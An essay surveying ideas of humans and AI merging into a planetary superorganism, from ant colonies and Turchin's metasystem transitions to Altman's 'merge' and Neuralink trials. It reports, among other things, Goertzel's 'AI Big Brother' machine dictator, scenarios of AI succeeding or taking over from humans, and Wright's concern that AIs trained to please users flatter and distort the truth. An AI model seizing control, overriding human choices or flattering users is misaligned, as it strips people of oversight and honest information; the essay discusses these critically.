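# Merging Humans and AI into a Planetary Superorganism, and Whether the Evolution of Intelligence Can or Should Be Stopped

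## What is meant by a superorganism and by merging with machines

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Some transhumanists expect humans and artificial intelligence to merge into a single planet-sized organism, and they regard attempts to stop intelligence from evolving as futile or even dangerous. Their opponents doubt that human values or agency would survive such a merger, and they think people can steer or halt the development of AI.

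Both camps take much of their vocabulary from biology, where words such as "superorganism" and "transition" have fairly exact meanings. People debating AI often use these words more loosely, and a claim that is plausible in the loose sense may be false in the exact one.

### The ant colony as an organism

A superorganism is a group of organisms so interdependent that the group acts as one organism, and natural selection may act on it as one. The standard example is the ant colony. In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, produces others of its kind, and protects itself and usually its offspring. He argued that an ant colony literally meets this definition.

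His evidence was mostly about how colonies live. A colony keeps its identity and usually resists fusing with other colonies. The queen and the young males and females that will breed correspond to an animal's germ line, the cells that pass on its genes, while the sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. A colony begins with a lone queen, who raises a few undersized workers on her own reserves. They take over the feeding and building, and the colony reaches maturity when it produces breeding males and females of its own. It may last thirty or forty years, although a worker lives three or four at most. A colony can also partly repair itself. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will rear a new set. If the queen is lost, a worker often begins to lay eggs, but an ant worker is unfertilised and cannot produce new workers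 or queens.

No individual directs the colony, not even the queen, who lays eggs but gives no orders. Biologists usually explain the coordination by self-organisation, meaning that order arises from many local interactions. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes how soldiers in the ant genus *Pheidole* give off a chemical that keeps larvae from becoming soldiers. When soldiers run short, this inhibition weakens and more larvae become soldiers. The paper argues that such loops are only part of the explanation, and that a honeybee colony also has a higher layer of regulation acting on them. It is also unclear whether a planetary superorganism would have such a layer, as its advocates sometimes picture it as a network without a centre and sometimes as a brain.

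The meaning of "superorganism" has also changed. Wheeler saw the colony as both a working body and something that evolves. According to Canciani and colleagues, the concept fell out of favour after the 1960s, when researchers came to prefer explanations based on genes and kinship. David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober later revived it with a narrower definition, under which a colony is a superorganism if selection between colonies outweighs selection among the insects within each one. Not every ant colony meets this definition. *Ecological change and conflict reduction led to a social circulatory system* (2025) points to living species in which workers can mate and lay eggs that become new queens, so colony members still compete to reproduce.

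A planet-wide superorganism of people and machines could be compared to an ant colony either as a working body or as a unit of selection. As a working body, it would need parts that depend on one another, a division of labour, and some way of regulating and repairing itself. The world economy arguably has a little of each. To be a unit of selection, it would also have to reproduce as a whole, and its members would have to stop reproducing independently. There is only one planet-wide civilisation, with no rivals and no offspring, so it is hard to see how selection between such civilisations could have shaped it. Wheeler was willing to count human societies as real organisms, but he set aside the philosopher Gustav Fechner's claim that the Earth is one, because it required too many assumptions from outside biology.

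### Natural selection and the major transitions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and a population evolves while all three hold. Individuals in the population differ from one another (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance).

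Lewontin observed that the conditions apply to molecules, cells and whole populations as well as to animals, and that inheritance may be cultural as well as genetic. Scarcity is not required, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Honeybee colonies also meet the conditions. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that colonies vary, leave daughter colonies, and resemble their parent colonies because each descends from a single queen. Because the conditions are so general, people can speak literally of the evolution of software or societies. But someone still has to show that the conditions hold in each case, and Lewontin warned that biologists of his day accepted selection on units other than the individual with very little direct evidence.

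Selection can also work at several levels at once and favour different traits at each. For example, a cell that ignores the body's signals to stop dividing outbreeds its neighbours for a while, but the body gets cancer.

In a major evolutionary transition, as the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry defined it, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce "only as part of a larger whole" (quoted in *Evolutionary Connectionism*). Mitochondria, which supply energy inside human cells, descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live alone. Single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects became colonies. Each transition produced a new evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection acts on it as a whole. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) stresses that the parts must lose the capacity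 to reproduce independently, so cooperation and complexity are not enough. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's "metasystem transition", another common term in this debate, is looser and requires only that many systems come under a new, higher level of control.

Why would any unit give up its own reproduction? Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, separates unions of relatives from unions of strangers. Among relatives the answer is Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping to raise siblings when

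*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, *c* the number of offspring it forgoes, and *r* its genetic relatedness to each. In a body that grew from one cell, both values of *r* are 1. In an insect family with one faithful pair of parents, both are one half. Either way they cancel, and helping pays whenever *b* is larger than *c*.

Unrelated organisms have no such shared stake. The ancestor of the mitochondrion came to live inside its host cell and reproduced along with it. The two became one individual because neither could leave descendants without the other. A union of humans and AI would have to be of this kind.

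Biologists disagree about how much conflict there can be within a group when a transition begins. Jacobus Boomsma, whose framework Bourke reviews, holds that transitions begin only in closed groups, where a pair founds the group and no new genes enter afterward, and never in open societies, whose members can find mates outside. Bourke accepts much of this but thinks the first insect colonies still had conflicts to settle, for instance over who replaces the founding queen. Human societies are open in Boomsma's sense, so on his account they are a poor starting point for a transition.

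Researchers have still asked whether humans are going through a transition. *Human societal development* (2023) traces the suggestion to the mid-1990s. In one scenario from *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), a whole society slowly becomes a crude organism. Another places the transition more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures. Unlike a planetary superorganism, a tribe has others of its kind to compete with.

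### Four things people call merging

In its broadest sense, "merger" means any joining of humans and AI into one functioning system. Writers use the word for at least four different things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The mildest form of merging with machines is daily reliance on AI, which Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, grades in five levels. At the first, a person could drop the tool without changing any habit of thought. The second is scaffolding, in which AI retrieves or organises information while the person keeps the goals and the judgement. Shi regards this as common today. At the third, now emerging, person and machine develop stable routines in which each one's next step depends on the other. At the fourth, their shared records shape what both do next, which may already happen in some workflows. At the fifth,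 which Shi lists as not established, they would jointly hold and revise memories of events and use them in many kinds of thinking. Heavy use alone does not lead to the fifth level, since a navigation system can become indispensable and still remain an outside aid.

A brain-computer interface is a device that connects a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. It changes how the person and the machine communicate. Whether it also changes who does the thinking depends on the system the brain is connected to.

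Uploading would mean copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. No one has done this with a human brain. The copy would have no biological body, and the main question is whether it would be the same person.

In biology, merging means that a human and an AI become a joint unit of reproduction and pass on their traits together. Rainey thinks this could happen without implants if children received copies of the algorithms in their parents' AI devices. An implant, however advanced, would not create a new evolutionary individual if it had no part in what the next generation inherits. Shi similarly distinguishes this kind of merging from the psychological kind, in which a human and an AI increasingly think as one mind, and says that either might happen without the other.

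### Merger, succession and human direction

In succession, AI replaces humans as the leading form of intelligence, whether or not humans survive. In a merger, people remain working parts of the leading system. When AI is under human direction, people stay separate from the machines and continue to make the important decisions.

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would succeed humans, and in 1865 he argued for something close to merger, both times in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. His 1863 letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, asked what creature would follow humans in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. He suggested that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would treat them kindly because they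 needed people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. Butler saw that machines might stop needing people to reproduce them, since machines already helped to make machines. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Butler took the opposite view in *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), also published in *The Press*. He argued that machines were extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as creatures with a future of their own. Humans had become "machinate" mammals. An umbrella was an organ, a pocket-book held part of a man's memory, and a railway train was a foot that five hundred people could own at once. Butler noticed an awkward consequence, that the rich have far more limbs than the poor. Both pieces are partly jokes, but people still disagree about whether machines are limbs or successors. The difference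 matters because a successor, unlike a limb, may have interests that conflict with those of humans.

### The planetary mind

Butler described many machines, and the idea that they and their makers might form one mind came from elsewhere. Thomas Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* traces it to the American geologist James Dwight Dana's work on crustaceans. Dana noticed that several lineages had independently come to resemble crabs, with enlarged heads and reduced abdomens. In 1852 he named this trend cephalization, and he came to believe that all life was tending towards bigger brains. Darwin thought this was madness, and Moynihan concludes that Dana found the pattern he wanted to see. The idea spread anyway, and in 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp set a cross-section of a telegraph cable beside one of a nerve.

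By the early twentieth century, writers were combining the comparison of society to a nervous system with the comparison to an ant colony. The zoologist William Patten claimed in 1920 that global industry was producing a "giant organism". Gaston de Pawlowski's 1912 novel had already imagined a darker version, in which world trade becomes an unconscious living thing that uses people as its cells. This case is hard to classify as either merger or succession, because the humans survive as parts but lose control. In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), people come to work like neurons in a vast artificial brain, a prospect Britton welcomed. Bertrand Russell, who admired Britton, did not welcome it, and asked whether anyone had reason to suppose that hair and nails like being cut. According to Moynihan, Wheeler also came to dread that humanity might be becoming like ants, whose workers have lost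 their wings, their fertility and the ability to live alone.

The best-known version of the planetary superorganism is the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth formed by human minds and their tools. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, and the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea in conversation during the 1920s. Teilhard thought evolution was converging on a final unity of consciousness, the Omega Point, which would reveal the divine. Vernadsky instead saw the noosphere as a geological fact, visible in the artificial compounds and new species that humans were adding to the planet. Both thought the noosphere was inevitable. Moynihan recounts that Vernadsky feared in the 1920s that atomic energy might lead to self-destruction, but in 1943 dismissed the danger of extinction because he thought the noosphere was too deeply rooted in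 the history of life. Past progress only weakly supports that conclusion, and neither man described a selection process that would guarantee it.

### The positions and where they part

Turchin, Gregory Stock, Francis Heylighen and others expect a planetary superorganism of people and machines and mostly welcome it. Others favour merging as a defence, so that humans can keep up with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms them at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some hold that no one can or should stop intelligence from evolving, even if that means succession. Critics of all these positions want unmerged humans to stay in charge of AI, or want to slow or stop its development, and many want both.

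Someone can expect an outcome and still want to prevent it. In 1863, Butler expected the machines to win and wanted people to smash them. The disagreement is about five questions.

1. Can anyone stop the development of AI, or slow it for long?
2. Does evolution lead towards a merger of humans and machines?
3. Would selection among AI systems, or among human-AI combinations, favour human interests?
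4. How much of a person, and of what that person values, would survive joining a larger mind?
5. If evolution does have a direction, is that a reason to follow it?

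## The case for a planetary superorganism of people and machines

People who expect a planetary superorganism argue that billions of people and their machines already depend on one another almost as the parts of a body do. They predict that these connections will tighten until the whole has something like a mind. Much of the theory is older than modern AI. Valentin Turchin laid its foundation in the 1970s, and the journalist Robert Wright gave it its latest form in 2026.

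### A new level of control

Turchin's central idea is the metasystem transition, the step by which separate systems come under a new level of control. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, written in 1989 and published in the journal *Kybernetes* from 1990, he and Cliff Joslyn, of the State University of New York, made it the basic step of all evolution. Their examples include the first molecules that copied themselves, many-celled animals, and human intelligence, which they attribute to a new ability to control how the mind links ideas. They regard human society as a further transition, still under way. Language does for society roughly what nerves do for an animal. It carries messages between people and lets them build shared models of the world, such as scientific theories.

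The definition of a metasystem transition does not involve reproduction, so it covers more than organisms. A firm that buys its suppliers and puts them under one board has arguably gone through such a transition, but nobody would call it alive for that reason. The world could also go through one without becoming an organism.

Turchin and Joslyn also held that natural selection produced the earlier transitions, but that evolution now works through people thinking up variants and deliberately choosing among them. If so, the earlier transitions are a weak guide to the next one, which would depend on what people decide.

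### Those who join and those who decline

The manifesto's forecast has two dimensions, width and depth. In width, existing cultures grow into a world society with a world government, and the biosphere comes under human control. In depth, some people connect their nervous systems directly and become "human super-beings".

Turchin and Joslyn offered this second step as a route to immortality. They thought of a person as a way of organising matter, with consciousness at the top of a hierarchy of control, and argued that this organisation could survive a partial or perhaps even a complete change of material. They also made an evolutionary argument for immortality. Natural selection tests genes by building bodies, so old bodies have to die to make room for new ones. In cultural evolution, new ideas come from brains, so each death destroys a source of them for no gain. This argument seems hasty,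 because death also removes people who hold power or settled opinions, and an immortal dictator could delay cultural evolution for a very long time.

The manifesto predicts that probably only a small part of humanity would integrate, because integration must be voluntary and would demand sacrifices, and because the wish for immortality varies from person to person. The rest would live on as "human plankton", much as single-celled life lives on beneath larger animals. But the manifesto also claims that people who stayed out could not compete, and that the integrated part would end up controlling the universe. It argues that only immortal beings would set out for stars that lie many human generations away.

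Four years later the two of them and the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen revised the passage in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* (1993). They changed the cosmos from a "battlefield" to an "arena" and removed the sentence about being unable to compete, but kept the claim that the integrated would control the universe. They also left open whether the outcome would be one being or a society of beings, which matters because a society of immortal cyborgs would not be a superorganism in any strict sense.

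### The organs of Metaman

Turchin and Joslyn put their super-beings in the future, but Gregory Stock argued in his 1993 book *Metaman* that a superorganism already exists. Metaman is his name for humanity together with its machines, crops and domestic animals, which he considered literally a single living being. He counted machines as part of it just as shells and teeth count as part of an animal, because living cells made them and the body relies on them, even though they are not alive themselves.

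The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book favourably that year in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*. The correspondences below come from Stock's text and Moravec's summary of it.

| In an animal | In Metaman |
|---|---|
| Shells and teeth | Machines and other durable human products |
| Circulation | Materials and energy moving by water, road, rail, pipe and cable |
| Nerves | Travellers, post and electronic messages |
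| Senses | Instruments that monitor the planet and society |
| Memory | Minds, libraries and data banks |
| Brain | Science, government and business, combining human thought with computation |
| Consciousness | Perhaps the mass media, which can turn the world's attention to one issue |

The list shows that the world economy performs many of the functions of an animal's organs, but not that anything coordinates those functions for the good of the whole. The last entry is probably the weakest, because Stock wrote only that Metaman "may evolve" a kind of planetary consciousness.

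A single planetary organism has no rivals, so natural selection has nothing to choose between. Stock answered that Metaman evolves by rearranging itself and by conscious design, and that Darwinian selection alone could never have produced anything so large and complex. Moravec described the process as internal competition, in which markets sort new devices and methods, and the successful ones spread everywhere. This is a reasonable explanation of why technology improves, but markets select products that people buy, which can leave the whole more fragile or worse for its members.

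Reviewers at the time remarked on Stock's optimism. Publishers Weekly called *Metaman* "supremely optimistic". Kenneth Haygood complained that Stock gathered facts to support each point but did not examine the forces that might work against his superorganism. Patric Hedlund pointed to the wars in Yugoslavia and doubted that Metaman's self-awareness would be enough to keep it from destroying itself. Even Moravec, who had reached most of Stock's conclusions independently, thought Stock should have mentioned the danger of relying on a single connected system, which can fail everywhere at once, as global depressions suggest. Moravec said he would feel more confident once there were several Metamen around the solar system or nearby stars.

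Moravec also thought that Stock greatly overrated the future of the human body and mind. Automation was already pushing people out of productive work, and he did not expect unaltered humans to stay competitive within the organism for long. They could hope for a comfortable retirement or help in rebuilding themselves. If he is right, machines would eventually largely take over from humans within Metaman, even though it began as a merger of the two.

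### How traces turn into control

Stock said little about why people with their own aims would come to act as one. Heylighen proposed a mechanism in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007).

The argument begins with efficiency. In any competition, whether to sell cars or win religious converts, the competitor who gets more from the same effort tends to win, and the others have to copy the winner or disappear. Heylighen, following the inventor Buckminster Fuller, calls this process of doing ever more with ever less "ephemeralization". His most striking example is communication. A 10,000-byte letter that took a month by horse travelled at about 0.03 bits per second, while the best fibre-optic cables carried billions by 2007.

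Efficiency lowers friction, the loss of energy or information at each step of a process. A billiard ball striking a row of others will move a dozen if the balls and table are hard and smooth, but perhaps only one if they are soft. Similarly, an action in a low-friction economy has effects much further away. People's plans therefore conflict with those of far more strangers, which Heylighen calls social friction.

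In this argument, cooperation is supposed to come from stigmergy, which is coordination through traces that individuals leave in a shared environment. Biologists first described it in termites and other social insects. For example, an animal crossing a field flattens the grass. Others find the flattened strip easier to walk on and flatten it further, until there is a path. The animals don't mean to cooperate, and they don't need to know that the others exist. Some traces rank things that already exist, as when ants reinforce the scent on a trail that led to food, or when Google ranks a web page by the links that lead to it. Others add something new, as when a wasp builds another cell onto a nest.

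Once the paths are well established, they largely determine where each animal walks, though each animal does little to maintain them. At that point, Heylighen argues, it is simpler to describe the environment as directing the animals than the reverse. The medium has become a "mediator" that coordinates its users. He expected the Internet to develop in the same way, first helping people to interact, then directing them and eventually controlling their interactions for mutual benefit. He uses the term "global brain" for a mediator that spans the world and manages its traffic intelligently. Its emergence would be Turchin's next metasystem transition.

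Wikipedia is his main example of people building something new in this way. Suppose someone writes a short, clumsy article about a bridge. A reader who came looking for something else sees that the date is wrong and corrects it. Another adds a paragraph on the engineer. A third insists that someone else designed the bridge, and after the name has changed back and forth a few times, a fourth writes that the sources disagree. These people may never exchange a message, because the state of the page is enough to prompt each of them. The site keeps every earlier version, so damage is easy to undo. Different wordings supply the variation, and later readers select among them by leaving some alone and changing others. An AI agent could take part in the same way, since it would only need to read the page and change it.

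Heylighen stresses that this works without a plan or a hierarchy. But Wikipedia also has written policies, and administrators who can lock a page or block an editor. Its volunteers set these up deliberately, by arguing with one another, so the higher level of control that a metasystem transition requires came at least partly from ordinary institution-building. Wikipedia supports Heylighen's claim that strangers can build something valuable through traces, but gives less support to his stronger claim that any medium able to accumulate traces tends to become a mediator on its own.

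He expects the mediator to be benign because, he says, people and the medium they share need different resources, so they have little to compete over and can easily evolve to help each other. This is plausible for a footpath but harder to accept for a medium made of AI systems that run on electricity and belong to companies that depend on attention and money.

Heylighen supports his forecast with a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

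d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

Here *N* is the number of people, *T* is the productivity of technology, *bT* is the number of people that technology can support, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. More people make more inventions, which in turn support more people. If population stays close to its limit, so that *N* ≈ *bT*, the second equation becomes d*T*/d*t* ≈ *bcT*². Under this equation, doubling *T* quadruples the speed at which it grows, and *T* reaches infinity at a finite date.

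The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. After that, families became smaller and the model no longer fit the data. Heylighen suggests that the same feedback now drives health, education and productivity, though he admits these are harder to measure. He reports extrapolations that put the point of infinite growth at various dates up to about 2060, but does not rely heavily on any of them. The model does not include control, and an economy could grow this fast without a higher level forming above it.

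### A steward made of people and AIs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives machines more of the thinking than Heylighen, whose web learns mostly from its users. In *World Wide Brain* (2002), he predicted that a global mind would emerge on the Internet and that humanity would merge with its technology. He compared the Internet of the time to a very young child and expected it to mature into a largely autonomous intelligence within a couple of decades.

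Goertzel later specified that a network, rather than any single program or robot, would become superintelligent. In this network, early systems with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problem, would work with groups of people and narrower AIs. The partnership depends on people continuing to contribute as the network's other members improve. If Moravec was right that unaltered humans would soon stop being competitive, the network would do better without them and could continue as a collection of AIs.

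Goertzel calls a collective of this kind a mindplex, a mind composed of other minds. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed that a global-brain mindplex oversee the transition to superintelligence. He saw two strong options for humanity. The first, "AI Big Brother", is a machine dictator that keeps the peace and stops anyone from building dangerous technology. The second, "AI Buddha", is an AI that repeatedly improves itself under a principle he named Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice together. He used "growth" to mean an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He tentatively preferred AI Buddha and wanted much more research on the risks of both.

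### What happens to individual freedom

Turchin and Joslyn believed that humanity must integrate or perish, but also that individual creativity drives human evolution, so totalitarian integration would be a dead end too. To resolve this contradiction, they compared the super-being to an animal's body. Cells kept feeding and dividing after they joined together, and the life of the animal arose through those activities. People in a super-being should likewise keep their free will as an "inviolable foundation". But the comparison may support the opposite conclusion, since a healthy body limits when its cells divide.

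Stock thought that Metaman neither enslaves nor diminishes anyone. People in rich countries can travel far, hear the best musicians and eat fresh fruit in winter, luxuries that royalty once would have envied. He also wrote that Metaman's long-term directions unfold "largely beyond individual control". These claims can both be true, because a person may gain more choice about how to live while losing influence over where Metaman is going.

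Heylighen compares the loss of freedom to obeying traffic lights, a small restriction that gets every driver home sooner. But the web he hoped for would also learn its users' preferences, including subconscious ones, and act on them before being asked. In his theory, selection favours arrangements that benefit those involved, whether or not they agreed to them.

Goertzel is the most explicit about what humans could lose. He conceded that if happiness and growth were the only aims, humans would be "basically begging to be transcended", because they are far from maximally happy. He added choice as a third aim partly for that reason. But when two beings want incompatible things, his principle is to favor the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. In a conflict between a person and a superintelligence, that would usually be the superintelligence. He also observed that a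 machine takeover looks different if humans slowly become the machines and feel that they are entering a new kind of humanity. That feeling may well make the change easier to bear, but it would not mean that people were able to refuse it.

### Wright's global brain

Teilhard called the noosphere a "brain of brains", with human brains as its neurons. Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, argues that some of the neurons will now be AIs. His earlier Nonzero essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, argues that a language model is itself a brain of brains because it learns from the writing of a vast number of people. Asking it about a historical event is roughly like having everyone who wrote about the event vote. A noosphere full of these models would therefore be a "brain of brains of brains".

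Wright's position has different policy implications from Stock's. He thinks AI makes a global brain more feasible, and also more necessary because he sees no realistic alternative that would protect human interests. But he also thinks AI makes it more dangerous to build, and that some versions would be miserable to belong to. Although he expects a planetary mind, he wants to slow down. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, that humanity is moving "too fast and recklessly" and must come together as a global community, and he called the idea of an AI race with China a "suicidal ideology".

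He also worries about what people select for in AI, because companies compete for users by training models to please them, and users do not reliably reward honesty. AIs acting as friends or lawyers will have reason to distort the truth somewhat, as people in those roles do. Part of his remedy is for people to keep "cognitive sovereignty", meaning control over their own thinking, and to get better at seeing the world from other points of view, with help from meditation and from AI itself.

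Anil Ananthaswamy, in Undark's *Book Review* (2026), found a "curious dissonance" in relying on the dangerous technology for the cure, though he allowed that Wright might be on to something. The dissonance is smaller if, as Wright hopes, some AIs are much better than others at encouraging fair-mindedness. But Wright also says that commercial pressure favours flattery, so he needs to explain who would pay for the better AIs. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2026) praised the book's calm tone and advice on tribalism, but criticised its practical proposals as thin compared with its talk of cosmic importance.

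Critics on the left object more to the politics. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) calls for scepticism, resistance and democratic control instead of accommodation. Scialabba (2026) agrees that the case for international control of AI is overwhelming, but notes that the case for nuclear disarmament was just as strong sixty years ago. He expects money to shape the noosphere more than any spiritual awakening will, and compares the spread of advertising through it to a cancer. Haygood found this sort of opposing force missing from Stock. In Heylighen's terms, whoever owns the medium gains by steering people in ways that do not benefit them.

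Jacob Bacharach opens The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, and Diderot's reply that an imam could make the same argument. The comparison shows why high stakes alone are not enough to decide which future to prepare for. This objection applies mainly to Wright's speculation that evolution may have a purpose. Wright himself points out that his case for international cooperation doesn't depend on that purpose.

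### Superorganism or well-connected economy

In *Robert Wright wrestles with the magnitude—and morality—of AI*, Wright told Johnson that there is already a global economy that processes information, but not yet a true global community. What evidence would show that the economy had become an organism?

More trade, faster communication and cleverer machines would not settle whether people and machines form a superorganism, because a well-connected economy would have them too. Dependence doesn't settle it either. A modern city would starve if its supplies stopped, but the farmers and hauliers who feed it are only earning a living. Even self-repair is ambiguous. When a harvest fails in one country, prices rise and farmers elsewhere plant more, so supply partly recovers although nobody acts for the sake of the whole.

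The two descriptions differ when each part gains by continuing to do something that harms the whole. A healthy body usually stops a cell that divides out of turn, without giving it anything in return. A planetary superorganism should similarly show regular and effective restraint of countries or companies that profit by damaging the rest, across many kinds of damage and with no easy way to opt out. The record so far is poor. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they did so through a treaty they were free to leave, and they have done much less about greenhouse gases. Stock himself wondered whether people could set aside their immediate self-interest long enough to deal with global problems.

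AI development is now the same kind of test. Companies and governments each have reasons to press ahead, even where their leaders say a slower pace would be safer for everyone. If they slowed down together and restrained those who refused, that would be better evidence of a higher level of control than any growth in computing power. It would meet Turchin's definition, though not the stricter biological one, which also requires the whole to reproduce. It is therefore odd to believe in a planetary superorganism while regarding restraint as hopeless, since a world that cannot restrain its parts is behaving like an economy rather than an organism.

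## Merging as a way to keep up with AI, and what the evidence shows

Moravec expected unaltered humans to stop being competitive before long, even inside a superorganism that began as a partnership. Some technologists conclude that humans should alter themselves. Most of them have no special interest in a planetary mind. They think AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything, and that people who join with it will have more say in what follows than those who don't.

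### The argument for joining

Three premises lead to the conclusion.

1. AI will surpass humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
2. People who stay separate from it will then lose their influence over events.
3. People who join with AI will remain a working part of the leading system, and so keep their influence.
4. Therefore people should join.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for merging humans with AI in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that superhuman AI "is going to happen" unless humanity destroys itself first, and that the process "probably cannot be stopped". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He concluded that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because otherwise humans would create digital intelligence and then fade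 into a side branch of evolution.

Elon Musk makes more of an engineering argument. In 2018 he said the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He said fingers were "just too slow". On this view, the third premise depends on speed, and people will keep their place if they can exchange information with machines fast enough.

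The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees merging more as the next stage of human development than as a defence. According to Fortune (2026), his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045. In the 2024 sequel, he expects tiny robots to link the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. The extra intelligence would then belong to the person, so there would be no rival to keep up with.

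The second premise seems plausible if the first is true. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* raises the concern that humans may be unable to maintain a "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of people and machines, among other breakthroughs. But the argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Altman's own examples count against it, because the people he describes lost influence by joining the system. He thought the merge had already begun because phones "tell us what to do when" and search engines determine what people think, and he admitted finding the algorithms very hard to resist.

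His argument about conflict has a similar gap. Connecting two parties doesn't change what either wants. Humans and AI systems can be one team without electrodes if the AI systems care about human well-being, and it is unclear why an electrode would help if they don't. Hudson (2017) objected at the time that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them.

### What Altman and Musk say now

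Altman has not dropped the idea. TechRadar quotes his June 2025 essay as saying that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 OpenAI put money into Merge Labs, a company he co-founded, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" to maximise human ability and agency. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, sets this reassurance against the 2017 post and against Altman's remark in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. (Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person is a separate question.)

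The two messages are hard to combine. In 2017 the reason given for merging was that AI would be a rival species, but if AI is a tool, people don't need to merge with it to be safe from it.

Musk's recent statements are more mixed. In June 2026 he promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" alongside restored speech, sight and walking, according to *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026). By October the emphasis was medical. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes one implant for paralysis, another for blindness, and a hope that later versions will help people walk and use their hands. There is little in these accounts about symbiosis as a means of survival. Musk may have changed his mind, or it may only be that a company running clinical trials has to talk about patients.

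### Brain-computer interfaces in late 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. According to Vance's LIFE magazine cover story, *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When he thinks about where a cursor should go, the implant picks up the activity of nearby neurons and a computer uses it to move the cursor. He can play chess, browse the web and send messages.

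Arbaugh's brain implant replaces his hand on the mouse. If he opens a chatbot, he still reads its answers on a screen, as everyone else does. The chatbot is no more a part of him than of any other user, so Vance goes too far when he writes that Arbaugh has AI fused into his brain.

Few people have such implants. heise online's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink* reported an early total of 15,000 hours of use. Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026, according to a post in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* independently documents London's share, seven operations in the last three months of 2025. The latest figure, 26 patients in June 2026, deserves some caution because it comes from a retailer's blog, Basenor's *Neuralink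 Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*. The Debrief put the 2025 world total, across all companies and laboratories, at fewer than 100. Musk has promised "high-volume" production. The head of a competing company told The Debrief she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands.

The trials test whether implants are safe and whether they restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Neuralink's PRIME study is about controlling computers and robotic arms, and its VOICE trial about speech. *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that a further study, LINK, was enrolling in December 2026 to test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers. None of these trials tests whether an implant makes a healthy person better at working with AI.

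Progress has been most impressive in speech. A speech implant records the brain activity that would normally move the lips, tongue and larynx, and software works out the intended words. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The Chinese commentator 老孙去也 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that this is one person and that Neuralink has published no full paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether 75 was an average or a peak. University teams had reached similar speeds in 2023, with 62 words a minute at Stanford and 78 at the University of California, San Francisco.

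A slower but arguably more important result came from the University of California, Davis. Over 19 months, a man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he needed no researchers present and could work full time. The implant has reconnected him with other people, but the argument that merging would help humans keep up with AI requires a benefit for people who can already talk.

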